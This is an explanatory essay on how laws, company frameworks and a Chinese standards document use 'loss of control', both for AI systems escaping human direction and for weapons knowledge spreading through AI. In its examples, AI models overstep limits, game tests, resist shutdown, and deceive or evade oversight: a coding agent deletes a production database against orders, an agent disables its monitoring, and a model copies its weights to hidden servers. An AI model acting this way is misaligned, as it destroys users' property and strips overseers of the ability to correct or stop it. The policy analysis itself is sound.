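# Two meanings of "loss of control" in AI policy: control over AI systems and control over weapons knowledge

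## What are the two meanings of "loss of control"?

In AI policy, "loss of control" can mean loss of control over AI or loss of control over weapons knowledge. Most laws, company policies and scientific reports use the phrase in the first sense, for a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An influential Chinese document also uses it for the danger that AI will spread the knowledge or capacity to make weapons beyond the people and rules meant to contain it.

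Both meanings appear briefly in official texts. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), usually called the EU Code of Practice, is a set of commitments that providers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show compliance with the EU AI Act. It defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...". The definition is in the safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

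The other statement comes from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released it in Chinese and English on 15 September 2025 (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). One entry concerns "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Sheehan and Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quote that entry in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* and call the danger weapon misuse, as most people outside China would.

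### Who loses control, of what, and to whom?

"Loss of control" doesn't specify who loses control, what they lose control of, or who or what has it afterwards. People in a single trade rarely notice, because their colleagues make the same assumptions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked at how other safety-critical industries use the term and found no common meaning. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flightpath, in cybersecurity it can mean strangers gaining access to personal data, and in defence it can mean an adversary gaining control of a nuclear weapon.

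The nuclear industry also uses "loss of control" in two ways. It can mean a chain reaction that ends in an explosion, as at Chernobyl, where the operators could no longer control the reactor but nobody else had acquired it. Loss of control over AI systems resembles this kind of accident. The term can also mean that a licensed radioactive source has gone missing. The source behaves just as it did in storage, and the worry is about whoever has it now, which is similar to the worry about losing control over weapons knowledge.

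With the gaps filled in, the two official statements come apart like this:

| Question | Loss of control over AI (*Code of Practice for GPAI*) | Loss of control over weapons knowledge (Framework 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses control? | The developer or operator; in the worst scenarios, humanity | States, and the agencies and laboratories that guard such knowledge under their rules |
| Of what? | An AI model or system | Knowledge of how to make weapons, and the capacity to act on it |
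| To whom or what? | Possibly the AI system, possibly nobody | Terrorists, extremists or other groups |
| What is the AI system doing? | Something that people cannot reliably correct or stop | Possibly just what its user asked |

The answer to who gains control of an AI system can be "nobody", because the definitions don't require the machine to seize power, as it usually does in popular accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that come to operate "outside of anyone's control", which a system can do without taking command of anything. The report also defines the relevant capabilities, such as deception, purely by a system's outputs and their effects. One can therefore speak of loss of control over AI without first deciding whether an AI system wants anything or has experiences.

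The idea that states are the ones who lose control is an inference. The entry in Framework 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, names who might gain the knowledge ("extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge") but not who loses control of it. States are the natural candidates because they make secrecy laws, issue export licences and sign arms treaties. How the knowledge leaks is clearer. According to a summary in China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state, the framework explains that developers often train AI models on broad collections of text, which may include foundational knowledge about nuclear subjects. Sheehan and Singer add a second channel, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents and uses them in its answer.

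The last row of the table matters most. Either kind of control can be lost without the other. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to culture a dangerous pathogen and gets a correct answer. The chatbot has followed his instructions, and its operator can still close his account or switch it off, so control over the AI is intact. But he now has information that a government wanted to keep from him. Now suppose a company gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) the job of tidying its servers, and the agent disables the monitoring software and keeps running after staff try to stop it. The company has lost control of an AI system, but nobody has gained any knowledge of weapons.

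### The neighbouring terms

Writers on AI risk have other words for most of this, and a reader needs them to follow the documents.

*Misuse* occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm; Bengio and colleagues call it malicious use. A fraudster who has a chatbot write his letters is misusing it, and he can do more harm if the chatbot works well. A *malfunction* occurs when a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. A chatbot that answers a medical question with an invented fact has malfunctioned, even if everyone involved meant well.

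*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It could still navigate as well as before, but it had learned the wrong goal. Misalignment is narrower than malfunction. Stix and colleagues distinguish it from "pure malfunctions", in which something breaks without any unintended aim, and argue that either could trigger a loss of control over AI. If they are right, solving misalignment completely would still leave some of the risk.

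*Proliferation* is an older term from arms control for the spread of weapons, or the means to make them, to states or groups that did not have them. It overlaps with misuse, but describes a change in who has what rather than something a person does. If the man with the pathogen question means harm, he has misused the chatbot, but knowledge has spread to him whatever his intent. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also uses the word, listing "weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" among the possible sources of serious risk. The European code therefore covers the second danger, but under a name other than "loss of control".

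*CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes weapons and materials that could cause mass harm. The Chinese list includes missiles, which deliver weapons and fall outside CBRN, but the quoted entry does not mention radiological weapons, such as "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available means. To measure it, researchers set two groups the same task, give one an AI model and the other, for example, only the internet, and compare the results. A model that reproduces a page found in any library reveals dangerous knowledge but gives almost no uplift. Any claim that AI has loosened control over weapons knowledge is a claim about uplift, because textbooks and journals were already available. Even someone who gains knowledge from AI may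 be unable to build a weapon, since they still have to get materials and equipment. Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how much those material barriers still hold people back.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer lets anyone download, run and change its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it answers. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it without a company monitoring its use. These points all apply to weapons knowledge. Sheehan and Singer regard Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights, and they quote its concern that open-source models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

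### Sorting AI risks by their source

Specialists commonly sort the risks of AI by where the harm starts. Bengio and colleagues use three categories. Malicious use includes crime and fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, where somebody intends the harm and AI helps. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, where the trouble begins in the system. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or weakened independent judgement, arise when a whole society takes up the technology.

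Under this scheme, loss of control over AI is an extreme malfunction, while the spread of weapons knowledge is malicious use. Bengio and colleagues do not call the latter "loss of control". Their chapter on weapons is also narrower than the Chinese entry, because it covers biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons or missiles.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which uses this scheme, had contributions from over 100 experts and an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy, so China's seat has limited significance, but its nominee could comment on a text that keeps the two risks apart.

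American companies make much the same distinction in their own rules. In the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind sets one group of warning thresholds for misuse, including CBRN threats, and another for misalignment. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists "Chemical & Biological" and "Loss of Control" separately, and its only other area is cybersecurity.

These categories overlap in some cases. Bengio and colleagues accept that a person might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, so a loss of control over AI can result from someone's intention. They also recognise a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens, which is closer to their systemic category.

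The word "systemic" can also mislead. Under the EU AI Act, it refers to large-scale risks, whatever their source, from the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* can therefore list CBRN weapons and loss of control as two separate "systemic risks". This doesn't contradict Bengio and colleagues, who use the term differently and put neither risk under it.

Framework 2.0 uses different categories, which SESEC describes as risks inherent in the technology, risks from its application, and derivative risks, meaning the wider effects on society and the environment. By that description, no category depends on whether someone intended harm, so a Chinese reader who works from these headings has no "malicious use" category in which to look for the weapons entry.

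The distinction matters in practice because the two dangers call for different countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer report that Framework 2.0 recommends that developers keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data to limit the spread of weapons knowledge. To guard against loss of human control over AI, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Neither measure can replace the other, because shutting down a model does not take back instructions somebody has already copied, and a model trained without weapons material may still resist being switched off.

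The same mistake would mislead anyone looking for the cause of an attack. An official who hears that "loss of control" caused a chemical attack, and takes the phrase in its usual sense, will have engineers search the model for hidden aims. If someone simply misused the model, there may be none. It would be more useful to ask who the user was, what they asked for, and why the safeguards didn't block the answer.

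## How do laws and international reports define losing control of an AI system?

Even in its usual sense, "loss of control" has no agreed definition. In 2025 an AI coding agent wiped an entire production database, the live data that a business runs on, although its instructions explicitly forbade any changes. Stix and colleagues use this incident to compare definitions. It is hard to classify because the agent disobeyed and destroyed something valuable, yet people easily regained control of it. Official texts differ on whether it would count as a loss of control over AI.

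The phrase "loss of control" is new. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI and found that most never used it, even where they described the idea. Existing definitions share a core meaning but differ in other ways. Some researchers reserve the term for systems more intelligent than people, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, writes of systems operating beyond human oversight rather than beyond human control. A system can be beyond oversight but still under control, as when a bank stops watching a trading program but can still switch it off.

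### Must control be gone for good?

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* limits loss of control to scenarios in which AI systems end up "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that is out of control for an afternoon, until an engineer cuts its access, does not meet this definition. The 2026 edition still describes systems "outside of anyone's control", but Stix and colleagues analyse the 2025 wording, with its clause about recovery.

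Stix and colleagues can't tell from the wording of that clause whether a case would qualify as loss of control if people could regain control only by causing enormous damage, for instance by shutting down a large part of the internet for a week. The wording is unclear on this because such a case would still have a path to regaining control.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, also from 2025, has almost the same sentence, but it uses "human control" instead of "anyone's control" and gives artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work, as an example. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is the first-named author of both texts, so their similarity is weaker evidence of consensus than it would be if they had unrelated authors. He also chaired one of the working groups that wrote the safety chapter of the EU Code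 of Practice, and that chapter uses a different definition.

In Shanghai the same year, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, who came from universities, AI companies and independent organisations, signed a statement that omits the recovery clause. It describes general-purpose systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". Because this description requires danger rather than permanence, it could cover a system that escaped everyone's control for only a day, if it was dangerous enough in that time, but would not cover a harmless program that nobody could ever find or delete. The statement also shows that experts meeting in China were using the first meaning of "loss of control" in the year TC260 released Framework 2.0.

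The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The loss need not be permanent or catastrophic. The full entry, as given in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, also lists possible sources of such risks, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

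The deleted database arguably qualifies under this wording. The user gave a clear order and the agent did the opposite, so the user could not reliably direct it. Stix and colleagues reach the same conclusion and add a less serious example, a model that cheats on a test to get an artificially high score. Neither case comes close to meeting the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it implausible that any system then on the market could meet that definition, but they thought some systems might already meet the European one.

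The European text describes people losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model. That wording means they can do none of the three, just as someone who has lost the ability to read or write can do neither. The coding agent would not meet that definition, because somebody could evidently still stop it. Stix and colleagues count it because they read the "or" to mean that losing any one of the abilities is enough.

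Another difficulty is that the definition describes a kind of systemic risk. Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must come from the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Samwald and colleagues say that doubts about the list of risks should be settled by consulting that definition and considering the probability and severity of harm. The loss of one database is minor by that standard.

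The broad reading still seems the better guide to what a company should do. The Code requires the company to assess a risk, which is different from deciding whether a past event counts as a loss of control. A model that ignores a direct order in an office may also ignore one in a power station, so a company that left the incident out of its assessment because someone stopped the agent would be discarding useful evidence.

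### Must somebody get hurt?

American lawmakers have put more weight on harm than on recovery. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The act does not define "loss of control", but the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report include "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Under the act, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

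The statute comes closest to defining loss of control when it describes catastrophic risk, which includes a model "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This is narrower than the European wording because, in ordinary English, evading control means getting around it, and an agent that merely carries out an instruction badly hasn't done that.

California's list does not cover the deleted database under its item on loss of control, because the incident, as Stix and colleagues describe it, involved no death or injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but the threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The law includes intangible property, so an extraordinarily valuable database could in principle meet the threshold. According to an analysis by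 the California State Assembly, lost equity value does not count as damage, so a crash in the owner's share price would not count toward the $1 billion.

The remaining item, on deception, is the only one on the list that requires no actual harm. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Because the item mentions only deception of the developer, it would not cover an agent that disobeyed its user, or even one that lied to its user about the missing data.

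The deletion therefore creates no duty to report in California. Another reason the duty might not apply is that it falls on whoever trained the frontier model, and a company that builds a coding tool on somebody else's model has not trained one.

A requirement of harm can also exclude much more serious cases. Suppose a frontier model copies itself to servers that its developer cannot find, then does nothing noticeable for months. If nobody can see a way to get it back, the case could meet even the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. In California, the developer would not have to report it as a loss of control, because nobody has died or been injured. The state's category for stolen or leaked model weights (the trained parameters) also requires death or injury, so the duty to report would probably depend on whether the model had deceived its developer while copying itself.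 By contrast, a one-minute fault could be a reportable loss of control if it caused a machine steered by a model to break a worker's arm.

New York has adopted nearly the same list in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. According to the reference article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the list includes loss of control of a frontier model causing death or injury. Like the earlier list, it also includes an item on deception and does not count lost equity value as damage. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The current wording comes from the amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaces the law's earlier article and takes effect on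 1 January 2027.

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the same day that Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill has the broadest of these definitions, which Stix and colleagues quote in full. It has seven parts, and a system needs to meet only one. One part covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators". The coding agent clearly meets this part, and so, read literally, does a chatbot that writes 150 words when its user asked for 100. Other parts cover a system that breaks its operators' rules, exceeds its intended scope, or subverts a shutdown mechanism.

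Only the last part mentions harm. It covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The harm condition seems to apply to that part alone, because the parts on rules and scope read as complete descriptions, and the senators could easily have put the words about harm at the front if they had meant them to apply to the whole list. A lawyer might still argue that "otherwise" extends the condition to the earlier parts, so that disobedience counts only when it endangers humanity. Under that reading, neither the database nor the chatbot would count.

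### What a developer has to do

Loss of control over AI is one of the systemic risks named in the EU Code, and a company that signs the Code must consider these risks for every model. The company also follows a set procedure to look for other systemic risks, but may find none. To assess loss of control, it works out scenarios in which people might lose control of the model, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

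Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties under the AI Act are mandatory. The European Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Samwald and colleagues caution that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. They wrote the safety chapter assuming that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may point to norms for the rest of the world. CSET also calls it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

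Unlike the Code's rules on assessment, its rules on reporting set deadlines by the kind of damage, and loss of control is not one of the kinds listed. A company has two days to send a first report if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deleted database might fall under serious harm to property, which would give the company 15 days.

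The rules on a model that copies itself to hidden servers are clearer in Europe than in California. The Code treats "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five-day deadline applies even if nobody is hurt. The term covers weights taken by "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor", so the deadline is the same whether the model escapes or hackers steal it. This makes sense for a first report, when the company may not yet know which has happened. The final report, due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident, must analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. An investigator would learn from it whether a person or the system started the incident.

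California's simpler reporting rule gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's ordinary deadline is 72 hours, and its emergency deadline is also 24 hours.

SB 53 also imposes duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that models evade oversight while the company uses them internally. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Developers must therefore document the risk of losing control regularly, although a particular loss of control becomes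 reportable only when it injures someone or meets another item on the list. According to Morrison Foerster, the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy do the testing. According to PolicySoup's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers of advanced systems would have to take part in an evaluation programme and provide materials on request, potentially including code, model weights and training data. The department would assess how likely loss-of-control scenarios and other incidents are. PolicySoup lists the bill as still in committee, so its definition is not yet law.

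| Text | What triggers the definition? | Must control be beyond recovery? | Does it require harm? | What duty follows in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | No, but the risk must be systemic | Signatories assess and reduce the risk; reporting depends on the damage |
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025 wording) | Systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes, "no clear path" back | No | None |
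| *Singapore Consensus* | Advanced systems operate outside human control | Yes, "no clear path" back | No | None |
| Shanghai statement | Systems operate outside anyone's control | Not stated | Catastrophic and existential risk, though not actual harm | None |
| California SB 53 | "Loss of control", undefined | Not stated | Yes, death or bodily injury | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
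| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | "Loss of control" | Not stated | Yes, death or injury | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Any of seven kinds of behaviour, including disobeying an instruction | No | Only in the last of the seven, on a literal reading | None yet; the Department of Energy would assess the likelihood |

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "loss of control", which the statute does not define.

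### Where the same texts put weapons

Although these texts differ over control, the laws among them put weapons in a separate category. This separation goes back at least to the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published for the summit, lists the risks on the agenda as "misuse, loss of control and societal harms". In its coverage of the Code, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a European Commission press release that likewise separates lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons from "loss of control over the model", a phrase that specifies what people would lose control of.

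The Code names four risks that signatories must always consider: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Every entry except loss of control begins with "Risks from enabling", followed by what the model might enable, such as a chemical attack or a large cyberattack. The weapons entry covers models that lower the barriers for "malicious actors" or increase the damage they can do. The entry on loss of control instead begins with "humans losing the ability".

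SB 53 makes a similar distinction. Its opening findings cite risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk then separates a model that evades control from one that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition also excludes information that anyone could get in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. This exclusion is a rough test of uplift, and it applies to knowledge. The items on control have no equivalent test, because whether a model obeys its operators doesn't depend on what information is publicly available.

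The Hawley-Blumenthal bill before the U.S. Congress makes the same division in more military terms. Under the bill, an "adverse AI incident" may involve a loss-of-control scenario or a risk of "weaponization" by a foreign adversary or a terrorist organisation. The bill lists these as separate items, followed by threats to critical infrastructure. Weaponization would therefore remain a separate item even on the broadest reading of the bill's definition of loss of control.

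A loss of control over AI can cause harm through a weapon, even when reports put the two risks under separate headings. Stix and colleagues searched the literature for scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and found 40. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Two of those 12 ended in an engineered pandemic and one in a large-scale war. These scenarios qualified because humans lost control of the AI system, so a pandemic that a terrorist caused with the help of an obedient chatbot would not have been included.

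### How companies draw the categories

Companies have written their own definitions, and these change quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared the Code's requirements with leading developers' safety frameworks as of that November. Meta's was then version 1.1 of the *Frontier AI Framework*, from July 2025. Meta has since issued a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, with a stricter definition than the European one. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, change, contain or stop AI systems that could have a significant effect on the real world, and "cannot feasibly regain" the ability to do so. The coding agent doesn't meet this definition. The word "feasibly" also partly answers the question that the *International AI Safety Report* left open, since control would still count as lost if nobody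 could realistically use the remaining ways to regain it.

Meta's framework aims to act before a loss of control becomes irrecoverable, so it focuses on failures in the company's ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it in operation. In one scenario, AI development speeds up so much that new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them. In another, a model disables or corrupts the software that monitors it. Meta could recover from either by pausing work or repairing the monitor, so neither is a loss of control by its own definition. Meta reasons that many routes to an irrecoverable loss pass through these failures, while the eventual harm may be impossible to foresee. This is a sensible approach to prevention, but it means the heading "Loss of Control" covers events well short of what the footnote under it defines.

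For chemical and biological weapons, Meta uses the vocabulary of arms control. Two of its three outcomes begin with "Proliferation", and the thresholds depend on how much uplift a model gives to people of a stated skill level. In the least demanding case, a small group with low or moderate skill becomes able to do complex laboratory work. The weapons entry in Framework 2.0 is based on a very similar fear.

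Google DeepMind's framework separates misuse from misalignment and addresses control under misalignment. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists it at version 3.0, from September 2025. Stix and colleagues quote its commitment to assess capabilities that a system could use to "undermine human control". The framework therefore emphasizes what a model could do if it had unintended aims, and covers accidents without such aims less well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was at version 2, from April 2025, but Stix and colleagues instead cite OpenAI for discussing loss of control among the societal impacts in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

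These companies don't have to use each other's definitions, and no regulator has imposed a common one. "Loss of control" over AI systems can mean anything from an agent ignoring an instruction to humanity permanently losing its say over what AI systems do. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study by Stix and colleagues, proposes three degrees to cover that range. Until governments adopt a similar scale, the deleted database is a loss-of-control scenario under the senators' bill, arguably an example of one under the EU Code, and not a loss of control under Meta's framework.

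## Why does a Chinese framework speak of losing control over weapons knowledge?

European and American texts have separate entries for weapons and for AI systems that escape control. Framework 2.0 does too, but in its English version both titles mention a loss of control. The entry on AI systems is titled "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control", and the title of the weapons entry begins "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities".

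The title about losing control over weapons knowledge was new in 2025. A year earlier, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) classified the same danger as misuse, as most Western documents do. The change probably came about because the focus moved from the person who abuses an AI system to the knowledge that spreads through it, and because the Chinese word *shikong* (失控), usually translated as "loss of control", can describe almost anything that has got out of hand.

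### Who issued the framework, and how it sorts risks

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, guided the work on Framework 2.0. According to Sheehan and Singer, two bodies under the regulator released it, TC260 and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre. The acknowledgements list government-linked technical institutes, research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. With so many contributors, it is risky to assume that one person compared every term with every other.

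The framework is guidance rather than law. The regulator's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a "technical document" of the standards committee. Sheehan and Singer compare it with the voluntary AI risk guidance from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Within four months of version 1.0's release, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. A term in the framework can therefore reappear in rules that companies must follow.

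Sheehan and Singer also conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, even though it has an official English translation. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the drafters had little reason to consider how an American arms-control official would read the Chinese heading.

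Framework 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, to the two in Version 1.0, inherent and application risks. SESEC explains that Framework 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is.

Version 1.0 classed both dangers as application risks, but put weapons under "real-world risks" and uncontrollable AI under "ethical risks". They seem to be further apart in Framework 2.0. China Daily lists the weapons entry among real-world threats, and the order in which Geopolitechs gives its examples of the three classes suggests that AI self-awareness is now a derivative risk. Both versions evidently treat the two as separate dangers.

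TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* succeeded Framework 2.0 in September 2026. It keeps the three classes and a principle on preventing loss of control, and its preface warns that self-improving AI systems might develop faster than people can foresee or manage.

### How weapons knowledge gets out

The weapons entry of Framework 2.0 is short enough to read clause by clause. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS), reproduces it in both languages.

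According to the entry, developers train models on large and varied collections of text, which include basic theory relevant to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Retrieval-augmented generation, which lets a model look up further documents as it answers, adds to what the model can supply. If nobody manages this effectively, extremists and terrorists could acquire this knowledge from models, and with it the ability to design, make and use such weapons. Existing control systems would then fail, and threats to peace and security would grow worldwide.

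Sheehan and Singer call this entry perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI models are trained on dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The entry's argument is weakest where it moves from knowledge to ability. It makes that step within a single clause and doesn't estimate how much AI would add to anyone's ability.

The terrorist appears only in the third step. Before that, developers collect text for ordinary reasons and add a search function that customers find useful. Nobody has misused anything yet, but according to the entry the danger is already building up. "Misuse" would be a poor title for the whole sequence because it describes only the later part. All the steps involve weapons knowledge getting past the arrangements meant to contain it, and *shikong* is a natural Chinese word for that.

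The last step also helps show who had control in the first place, which the title leaves open. The Chinese for "existing control systems" is 现有管控体系. Its word for management and control, *guankong* (管控), ends with the same character as *shikong*. The entry doesn't list these systems, but states run most of the obvious candidates. This makes it more likely that states are the ones who lose control, though the text doesn't name them.

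The English version mistakenly describes terrorists acquiring knowledge "Without insufficient management", which literally means that they could do so only if management were adequate. The Chinese version states the condition correctly: 如不能有效管控, "if [people] cannot effectively manage and control [it]". Any argument that depends on the exact English wording of this entry should first be checked against the Chinese.

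### The entry on AI that escapes people

The entry on AI systems describes a much more dramatic scenario than the deleted database. In the future, AI might make a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence, then obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humanity for control. The Chinese text says this "cannot be ruled out" (不排除), which is more cautious than the "may" in the English version.

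This entry uses the first meaning of "loss of control", but narrowly. It leaves out a coding agent that ignores an order and wipes a database, because that agent has made no leap and is not competing with anyone. The entry also mentions self-awareness, whereas the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report* leave consciousness aside.

Other parts of Framework 2.0 treat human control more practically. According to an appendix on trustworthy AI quoted by Sheehan and Singer, people should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. A new governance principle calls for trustworthy application and the prevention of *shikong*. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* mentions an expert commentary on the regulator's website that links this principle to a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario.

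Chinese regulators have since applied the phrase to more ordinary failures. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The deleted database would be an example. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent.

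### From misuse to loss of control

Comparing the two versions of the framework in English shows how much the weapons entry changed and how little the AI entry did.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Framework 2.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the weapons entry | "Risks of misuse of dual-use items and technologies" | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of the listed weapons |
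| Where the danger starts | Improper use or abuse of AI | Weapons-related theory in training data, with retrieval adding to it |
| Who might benefit | "Non-experts" | Extremist groups and terrorists |
| Feared result | Serious risks to national, economic and public health security | Existing control systems fail, and threats to peace and security grow |
| Title of the AI entry | "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" | "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control" |
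| What sets it off | The fast development of AI | A sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence |
| What the AI might do | Obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power, try to seize control from humans | Nearly the same list, ending in competition with humanity for control |

Sheehan and Singer list the misuse of weapons among the areas that Framework 2.0 covers more broadly than version 1.0. Version 1.0 had already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, synthesise, acquire and use these weapons, which is close to what other researchers call uplift. Framework 2.0 added an explanation of where the knowledge comes from, which shifted the focus from how much skill people need to who can get the knowledge. The older entry also covered cyber weapons, which the newer one leaves out.

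The countermeasures show the same shift. In 2024, Version 1.0 already told developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. But in the table that matches risks with remedies, TC260 listed this rule under improper training data and data leaks, not under weapons. For weapons, it listed two measures aimed at users: limit what a system can do to what its users need, and trace the end use of AI systems so that nobody applies them to making weapons of mass destruction. By the following year, the weapons entry began with training data, and Sheehan and Singer list the exclusion of sensitive data among its countermeasures.

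TC260 already used the English phrase "loss of control" in version 1.0 of the framework, in an entry on AI in finance, energy, telecommunications and traffic. Improper use or an outside attack might cause a system in these fields to slow down, stop or go out of control. A driverless car that hackers have interfered with would be an example. TC260 thus used the phrase in a third, more everyday sense before applying it to weapons knowledge.

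### What goes out of control in *shikong*?

*Shi* (失) means to lose, and *kong* (控) means to control. Together they usually form a verb that takes no object, and its subject is whatever goes out of control. A car on an icy road can *shikong*, and so can an epidemic or a person's temper. The speaker doesn't have to mention who was supposed to be in control.

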